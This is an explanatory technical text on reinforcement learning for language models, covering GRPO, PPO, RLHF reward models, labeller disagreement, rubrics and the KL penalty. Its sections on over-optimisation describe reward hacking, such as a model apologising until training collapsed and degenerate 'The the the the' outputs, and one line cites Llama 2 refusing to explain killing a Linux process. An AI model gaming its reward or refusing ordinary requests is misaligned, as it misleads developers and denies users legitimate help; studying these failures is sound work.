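The second step, perhaps a dropped minus sign, gets most of the blame. Using only these immediate changes keeps noise low but relies heavily on the second network being right. The alternative is to subtract each prediction from the final result, which gives −0.6, −0.7, −0.2 and −0.2. PPO normally blends the two with a setting λ:

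Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the change in prediction plus any reward at that step. Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical value of λ, which makes each token's advantage depend mostly on the next 20 or so values of δ.

PPO for human preferences takes a lot of memory because it keeps four networks: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the frozen reference model for the KL penalty.

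### What GRPO removes

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for training on mathematics. It keeps PPO's ratios and clipping but drops the value function. Instead, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If a wrong response has 200 tokens and only one is a mistake, such as a dropped minus sign, all 200 get −0.58.

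The advantages depend on how many responses succeed.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, a success or failure that is rare within its group has a large effect on the update. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no learning signal, so GRPO effectively skips it.

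*REINFORCE leave-one-out*, a related method, uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline. In the example, this gives advantages of +0.86 and −0.29, the same three-to-one ratio. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* accordingly describes GRPO as "not a special RL algorithm". The advantages differ mainly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for prompts with mixed results, GRPO's average update is a rescaled version of the true policy gradient. In large groups, the scaling factor is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. The factor is 2 when p = 0.5 and about 10 when p = 0.01.

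It is less clear how much these techniques improve results. Xie and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with one response per prompt and the raw 0-or-1 reward in place of an advantage. Accuracy on unseen problems rose by 0 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. Adding GRPO's advantage raised accuracy by another 0 to 10 points. With the raw reward, a wrong answer produces no update apart from the KL penalty, so most of the improvement in these small models came from correct answers alone.

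### The case for calling it supervised learning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the usual setup turns reinforcement learning into a form of supervised learning. They point to two structural assumptions, that a state is just the sequence of actions so far and that the algorithm spreads a single final reward evenly over the tokens. In their view, these assumptions reduce the decision process to a contextual bandit in which the complete response is the arm and generating tokens only builds it.

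They then simplify GRPO's objective. They drop the KL penalty and assume the ratios stay within the clipping range. The advantage is the same for every token, so they move it outside the sum over tokens. Finally, they split the responses into correct and wrong ones. The resulting objective raises the log-probability of the correct responses and lowers that of the wrong ones, with a weight for each group.

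This looks like *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model repeatedly generates responses, a checker marks them correct or wrong, and the model trains on the results. The usual version trains only on correct responses. Samineni and colleagues added a version that also lowers the probability of wrong responses, giving each kind a weight of 0.5. It skips groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

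They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They also took models trained on GSM8K and tested them on MATH-500, a harder set. The scores below are percentages of problems solved.

| Model and test | GRPO | Filtered, correct and wrong | Filtered, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | – |
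| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

The GSM8K results support the claim that the methods perform alike, since they differ by only 0.6 points after training, against a starting score of 65.3 for Qwen3-8B. The 5.5-point gap on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is harder to dismiss, because the random choice of about 1,000 test problems would rarely produce a gap that large. The KL penalty doesn't explain it either, because GRPO without the penalty still scored 70.8. GRPO's larger weights for rare successes may be the reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. On MATH-500, the filtered method did better by 15 points.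 It raised the Llama model's score from 40.8, while GRPO lowered it. If the two methods were the same algorithm, their results should not differ this much unless training is very unstable.

### Reading the equivalence in both directions

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't determine which side should be named after the other. The method closest to GRPO draws samples from the current model, scores them, and raises or lowers their probability according to the score. This is a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1. Its weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so it is also REINFORCE with a 0-or-1 reward and a constant baseline of 0.5. The implementation also uses importance ratios and clipping, which come from PPO.

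Xiong and colleagues state the correspondence from the other side, describing REINFORCE with these rewards as fine-tuning on correct samples and "unlearning" wrong ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from supervised learning and reach GRPO. They treat the old policy as a mixture of two policies, one that writes only correct answers and one that writes only wrong ones:

π_old = r π⁺ + (1 − r) π⁻,

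where r is the share of correct answers. Once r and the old policy are known, a model of the correct answers implies a model of the wrong ones. Suppose r = 0.25 and the old policy gives a certain wrong answer a probability of 0.30. If the model being trained still gives it 0.10, the implied "wrong" policy gives it (0.30 − 0.025)/0.75, or about 0.37. If the trained model lowers it to 0, the implied figure rises to 0.40. Fitting the wrong policy to wrong answers by maximum likelihood therefore pushes them out of the correct one. With suitable weights for the prompts, Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is the same as GRPO's when every update uses fresh samples. In their tests on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the method matched or beat GRPO.

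Many versions of the update behave alike because they move the model in the same direction on average. Let p be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. The average of ∇ ln π is ∇p/p over correct responses and −∇p/(1 − p) over wrong ones, or 0.75 and −0.25 in the one-parameter example. Raising the probability of correct responses, lowering that of wrong ones, or doing both therefore moves the model on average in the direction that increases p. This holds for a single prompt with fresh samples, provided that the weight on each response depends only on whether it is correct, and not on other properties such as its length.

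Training results depend on more than the average direction of the updates. When Samineni and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, both Qwen-2.5 models did about as well as the others on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown. Noise is the likely cause, because when successes are rare, a typical wrong answer gives very little information about where the right ones are. Xiong and colleagues found a different weakness in training only on correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved faster at first than it did with GRPO, but its probabilities quickly became concentrated on fewer responses and GRPO overtook it. The average score over three mathematics benchmarks was 52.3 for this supervised method and 56.3 for GRPO. Adding importance ratios and clipping, both taken from PPO, raised the supervised method's score to 56.1.

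These methods differ from ordinary supervised learning mainly because the model generates the training data, which change as the model does. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tests the claim that filtered fine-tuning can match GRPO. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the base model, and drawing new samples from the current model closed about 30% of that gap. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, reports that performance fell sharply at every model size when training left out both fresh samples and wrong answers. The benefit of fresh samples shrank as models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

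Spreading the reward evenly is also less of a problem than it sounds. Plain REINFORCE does this across actions when the only reward comes at the end, and MENACE does it across the boxes used in a game. Tokens still end up with different credit because responses differ. Suppose all eight responses in the group begin with "Let". The total push on that token is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If both correct responses then choose "subtract" and only one of the wrong ones does, "subtract" gets a total of about +2.9. Even credit is therefore noisy, but not wrong. A value function could reduce the noise, but Qwen3-8B trained with PPO, which uses one, scored 91.8 on GSM8K, no better than with GRPO. Problems that short may not need finer credit, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that work through hundreds of steps.

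Samineni and colleagues' criticism is narrower in places. In an earlier workshop abstract of *RL in Name Only?*, they called the standard approach "effectively equivalent to outcome-driven supervised learning", while in the fuller version they specify an *on-policy variant* of such learning. They also wrote in the workshop abstract that reinforcement learning "writ large" can be a great tool for language models. Clay and colleagues largely agree with them about how the training works. They accept the contextual-bandit description but still call the training reinforcement learning.

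### Why responses get longer

Responses often grow longer during this kind of training. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted R1's longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute the added length mainly to the even spread of credit.

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each response, so each token's contribution is divided by the response's length. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, and a model that often fails can reduce its penalty by writing more. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

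The measurements fit this account. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained on Countdown with either GRPO or the filtered method that uses wrong answers, its wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer, while its correct responses barely changed in length. Some of the growth could come from selection, since the problems a model still gets wrong late in training are the harder ones. But training only on correct answers also left harder problems unsolved, and the wrong responses under that method didn't grow in the same way.

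*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of dividing by length separately from that of spreading credit evenly. Its version of GRPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage but doesn't divide by the response's length or by the standard deviation. Wrong responses became substantially shorter than under the original GRPO, with similar accuracy. The bias therefore comes from the division by length, not from the even credit. All five open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues examined also divided by length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every passage has the same length.

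The bias doesn't account for all the growth in response length. In the corrected version, responses still lengthened as rewards rose, though they stopped growing out of control. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the effect minor in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO, where correct samples dominate and responses tend to shrink. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that lengths kept rising when a trillion-parameter model was trained with a loss that counts tokens rather than averaging within each response. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but raised reward only slightly.

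## Reward models learned from human judgements

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all need a score for each response. A short program can check the answer to 17 + 25, but nobody knows how to write one that can tell whether a joke is funny or a summary is good. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead fits a reward model to people's judgements and uses the model's score as the reward.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

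The method first succeeded with robots and games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or put into a formula. One goal was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

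"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports experiments on tasks whose programmed reward was hidden from the agent. On eight robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those from training on the real reward. Atari games needed about 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, for example, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and a network trained on their judgements scored the rest.

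Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Readers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on example summaries, the figure was 43%.

OpenAI then extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the model's responses. They had about 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 with no human labels, the last used for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those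 of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison combines the effects of the example answers and the reward training, and labellers' ratings improved after each stage.

### Turning choices into a score

First the model writes several responses to a prompt. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

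P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training minimises the cross-entropy of the choices that people made:

L = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if the person chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

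Training the reward model is supervised learning, with the person's choice as the correct answer. Reinforcement learning starts only when the language model trains on the reward model's scores. For InstructGPT, this stage used PPO with one score per response, a setup that Ouyang and colleagues call a "bandit environment".

Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so the comparisons don't indicate whether two responses were both excellent or both terrible. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. This shift would make no difference in GRPO, where the constant cancels out.

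The formula also assumes that one scale explains every choice. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 on that scale, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in rating predicts who will win. Real choices need not fit one scale, because a labeller might choose between A and B on accuracy, and between B and C on humour. People also make careless mistakes even when one option is clearly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random.

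### How often people agree

Labellers often disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the summarisation study, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For summaries of news articles, labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. These figures reflect careful work, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts them with an earlier OpenAI project in which people chose the best of four responses, so chance agreement would have been 25%. Researchers on that project agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

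Disagreement between labellers limits how well any reward model can predict an individual's choice, but the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the limit. Suppose that labellers are interchangeable and every pair is equally hard. If each labeller picks the better response 83.6% of the time, two of them agree in 0.836² + 0.164² = 72.6% of cases, and a perfect reward model would predict a labeller's choice 83.6% of the time. Suppose instead that all labellers agree on 45.2% of the pairs and guess at random on the rest. Agreement is again 72.6%, but no reward model could predict more than 72.6% of choices. InstructGPT's reward models were right 72.4% of the time for labellers whose choices they had trained on, and 69.6% for others. The first figure may be close to the limit or about 11 points below it.

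Later data also show a lot of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. Individual annotators are not very consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave on pairs of similar prompts. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in one widely used dataset, and on about a third in another.

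Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and differences in values. A single score doesn't distinguish these causes. If 60% of readers always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap would be the same if every reader picked the short answer 60% of the time. A model that only maximises the score will give everyone the short answer. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

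### What comparisons add to examples

A model can learn from comparisons to do things that the labellers cannot demonstrate. Labellers could recognise a better backflip without having to control the robot's joints. Likewise, a labeller who writes badly may still judge writing well.

Human judgements also separate serious mistakes from trivial ones. Imitation penalises any departure from the example text, whether the model invents a fact or picks a different synonym. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one reason why imitation doesn't lead to good summaries. A labeller comparing two summaries can ignore the synonym and reject the summary with the invented fact.

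Comparisons also provide negative examples, drawn from the model's own output. If a model ends every answer with an irrelevant question, labellers will see this and can mark it down, but they would never see it in a collection of good answers. Goldberg (2023) argues more formally in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a teacher who supplies only correct examples can mislead the learner by leaving some out. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 4, 8 and 12 and concludes that the rule is "even numbers", when it is really "multiples of four". More correct examples will never contradict the mistake, but the learner's answer about 6 will reveal it.

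These advantages are harder to quantify per hour of labelling. The summarisation labels took thousands of hours, so Stiennon and colleagues couldn't also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries. Their reward-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5 percentage points. Learning from negative examples doesn't require a reward model either, since direct preference optimisation learns from the same comparisons without one.

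### Can imitation teach a model to make things up?

Goldberg thinks another argument matters more, and credits it to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining, such as what commonly causes flu, but not to summarising a supplied text or writing a story.

Suppose the example answer to a question about an obscure battle gives the year as 1312. If the model has that fact stored, fine-tuning teaches it to answer from stored facts. If it doesn't, the model may memorise this one answer, which does little harm, but if it generalises, it learns to give a precise year whether or not it has one stored. The developer can't easily avoid such examples, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has stored. In reward training, the model generates the answers that are scored, and made-up answers are usually wrong,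 so they score badly.

Reward can also teach a model when to say "I don't know". Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0 and −3, for example, guessing has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, so guessing is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.75. Abstaining can be rewarded only if the model already does it sometimes, so Goldberg proposes first training the model on some supervised examples of "I don't know".

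A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that the InstructGPT results show the opposite, because models with added reward training made up information more often than models trained only on examples. Another commenter replied that this holds only for the largest model, and by a small margin. More importantly, the test used tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, and Goldberg had excluded those tasks from the argument. InstructGPT did give truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But GPT-3 had neither kind of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from reward training or from imitating examples.

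Goldberg identifies a real risk in imitation, but the conclusion that developers *must* use reinforcement learning is too strong. A developer could question the model first and write "I don't know" as the example answer wherever it fails. This would still require scoring the model's own answers, which Goldberg, who uses the term broadly, would count as reinforcement learning. Reward also helps only if the scorer can spot a false answer, and a labeller who doesn't check the date of the battle may well prefer a confidently invented one.

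### When the reward is an estimate

In RLHF, unlike in noughts and crosses, where the rules determine who has won, the developer has to estimate the reward from a limited number of choices made by labellers. That estimate defines the task the language model is trained on, so hiring different labellers would produce a different task, even with the same algorithm and prompts.

Even tens of thousands of prompts, with a few responses each, cover only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that many different reward functions fit the collected judgements perfectly but score other responses differently. Reinforcement learning then changes which responses the language model writes, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything the labellers saw.

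Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They addressed this by continuing to ask people about the agent's latest behaviour during training. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were between outputs from models that had not yet had any reward training.

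*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes three separate ways developers measure success. They check whether the reward model predicts held-out human choices, which it typically does 60–75% of the time; whether the language model earns a high score from the reward model; and whether the finished product does well in tests and with users. Progress on one measure doesn't guarantee progress on the others. As a symptom of this mismatch, the paper cites Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

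### Over-optimisation

A reward model can be right about most responses and still be a bad target. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible responses to a prompt. The reward model ranks the two common ones correctly but overrates a rare, bad one.

| Response | Probability | True quality | Reward model's score |
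|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Bad but overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Now use *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

| n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Selecting lightly for reward model score mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones, but selecting heavily nearly always picks a response that the model overrates. This problem is called *over-optimisation*. A developer who watched only the score would miss it, because the score rises throughout.

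Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with real readers. Light training against an early reward model improved their summaries, but with heavier training readers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with readers' preferences.

To measure the effect properly, researchers would need far more human judgements than they could afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one, the gold score followed two simple curves:

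best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they reverse. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to its starting value of zero when d reaches 7.4. If β is 0.4, the curve peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5. Larger proxies had lower values of β, so they allowed more training before the gold score fell. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

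Simple noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy have true scores that are, on average, 1 point above average. Choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still improve true quality, but only by half as much as the proxy score rises. For true quality to drop, the errors have to be worse among the highest-scoring responses, as in the three-response example.

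The problem comes from selecting hard on an imperfect measure, not from reinforcement learning specifically. Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern without changing the model's parameters, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods with no separate reward model. The gold experiment may understate the problem for human feedback, because real labellers, unlike the gold model, don't always give the same answer.

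Over-optimisation persists in newer systems. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model trained with it apologised more and more until training collapsed. A review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that over-optimisation follows a consistent pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the one before.

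### Written criteria and AI judges

In 2025 and 2026, language models often did the judging in preference training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, had a model compare responses using a short list of written principles. As *EvoRS* (2026) describes, developers have since moved from broad principles to *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria written for a particular task or even a single prompt.

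*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the usual way of turning a rubric into a reward. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion. A program adds up the weights of the criteria it meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. A rubric for a question about chest pain might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
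|---|---|
| Tells the reader to call emergency services | 5 |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 |
| Is brief | 1 |
| Recommends a dose of a prescription drug | −3 |

A brief response that tells the reader to call, but lists no other signs, scores (5 + 1)/9 = 0.67. If it also recommends a dose, it scores 0.33. A rubric with the single criterion "the final answer is correct" gives an ordinary verifiable reward, so rubrics span the range between judgements of taste and automatic checks.

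People are now less involved in judging individual responses and more involved in setting the criteria. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), which trains models to build web applications, human experts decide what an application should do and a language model helps write this up as separate requirements, such as a panel opening when the user clicks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the whole rubric from a question and a reference answer, labelling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) goes further by having the model grade its own responses during training, though it tested this only on medical questions.

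Rubrics make it easier to see why a response scored well, and a developer can correct a bad criterion without collecting thousands of new comparisons. But rubrics are still estimates of what people want. A response can meet every criterion and be useless for a reason the rubric omits, and the judge can be wrong about whether a response meets the criteria.

### "Just barely RL"

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued on X that RLHF barely counts as reinforcement learning. His post, *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024), compares it with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo played games and was trained to win them. Karpathy imagines training it by RLHF instead. Labellers would choose the board position they preferred from each pair they were shown. A reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check"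 from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that look good to people.

Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning. Worse, the program would soon find strange, worthless positions that the reward model scores highly. Language models also find worthless outputs that score highly, and may end up answering many prompts with something like "The the the the". Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the language model will find others, so developers have to stop training it after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo could keep improving because nobody can cheat the rule that decides who won.

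Karpathy argues that RLHF lacks the power that made reinforcement learning famous. He still considers it useful, mainly because labellers can pick a good poem more easily than they can write one.

An imperfect reward changes the task but not the method. REINFORCE and PPO accept a score from any source, so a developer could replace a reward model with a check on who won a game and keep the same update. Christiano and colleagues wrote that once they had a learned reward, they were left with "a traditional reinforcement learning problem". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that RLHF is more than supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the model trains on its own scored responses.

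Karpathy's own example supports this reply. No labeller demonstrated "The the the the" as a good answer. The model found it by trial and error, and the reward was at fault. The agent that played endless Pong rallies also had a faulty reward, and few people would deny that it was a reinforcement learner.

The AlphaGo comparison is more convincing as a point about how far training can go. AlphaGo also had a network that evaluated positions, but DeepMind trained it on the results of games and could always correct it with more games. In RLHF, corrections have to come from more human judgements, which are slow, expensive and inconsistent. This limits the model to the quality its judges can recognise, although that may be higher than the quality they can write themselves. Readers in Stiennon and colleagues' study, for example, preferred the model's summaries to those written by people.

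Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Within months, developers were training models on large sets of mathematics and programming problems whose solutions could be checked automatically. Karpathy's examples of tasks without an objective reward included telling a joke and summarising an article, and the rewards for these still depend on somebody's judgement or on a model of it.

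## The penalty for departing from the pretrained model

In RLHF, the KL penalty for departing from the reference model limits over-optimisation by keeping the trained model's output close to the kind of text that labellers judged. The penalty also changes which policy is best, and some researchers conclude from this that RLHF is a form of statistical inference.

### What pure reward maximisation produces

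Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward starts at 0.4. Moving probability from A or B to C always raises it, so the policy with the highest average reward produces C every time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this *distribution collapse*. C would take all the probability even if the rewards were perfect and the model had tried everything. In a 2021 experiment, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a model for any text that contained the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the model ended up producing very similar texts that repeated the name as often as possible.

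Collapse does little harm when the prompt is a sum such as 17 + 25, but a model that always writes the same story is not much use, even if the story is good. Korbak and colleagues add that a spread of answers has some value even when only one is right. The spread shows how uncertain the model is, and a program can sample several answers and take the most common one.

With right-or-wrong rewards, many responses tie for the top score, and any division of probability among them gives the same average reward. Training still favours the correct responses that the model already writes often, because they are reinforced more often. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without a penalty collapses to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

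### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where β sets the price of departing from the reference model. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in the first formula, π_ref cancels, leaving

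J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

With β = 1, the numerators for the three responses are 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities in the second row.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
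|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.962 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| Best policy, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, a policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The best policy's total is 1.02 − 0.34 = 0.68.

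The penalty doesn't guarantee variety. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a commonly used β is 0.001. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the best policy makes the better one about 10⁴³ (e¹⁰⁰) times as likely as the other. If their rewards are equal, the best policy keeps their original ratio for any β, so a correct answer that starts out 20 times rarer than another correct answer stays 20 times rarer.

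GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward for each good response just enough to make that response as likely as the good response that the reference model prefers. For the answer that is 20 times rarer, the addition is β ln 20, which is only 0.003 when β is 0.001. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective rather than the algorithm, but divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it.

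### Training as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule starts with a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to different possibilities before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results into a *posterior*. The formula for the best policy, π*, has the same form. Korbak and colleagues read the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

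The Bayesian interpretation is literal for some rewards. Suppose the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the posterior is the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the base model can write only two texts, which are equally likely and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. For most other rewards, the evidence is the assumption that a response is "optimal", and the developer sets the strength of that evidence by choosing β.

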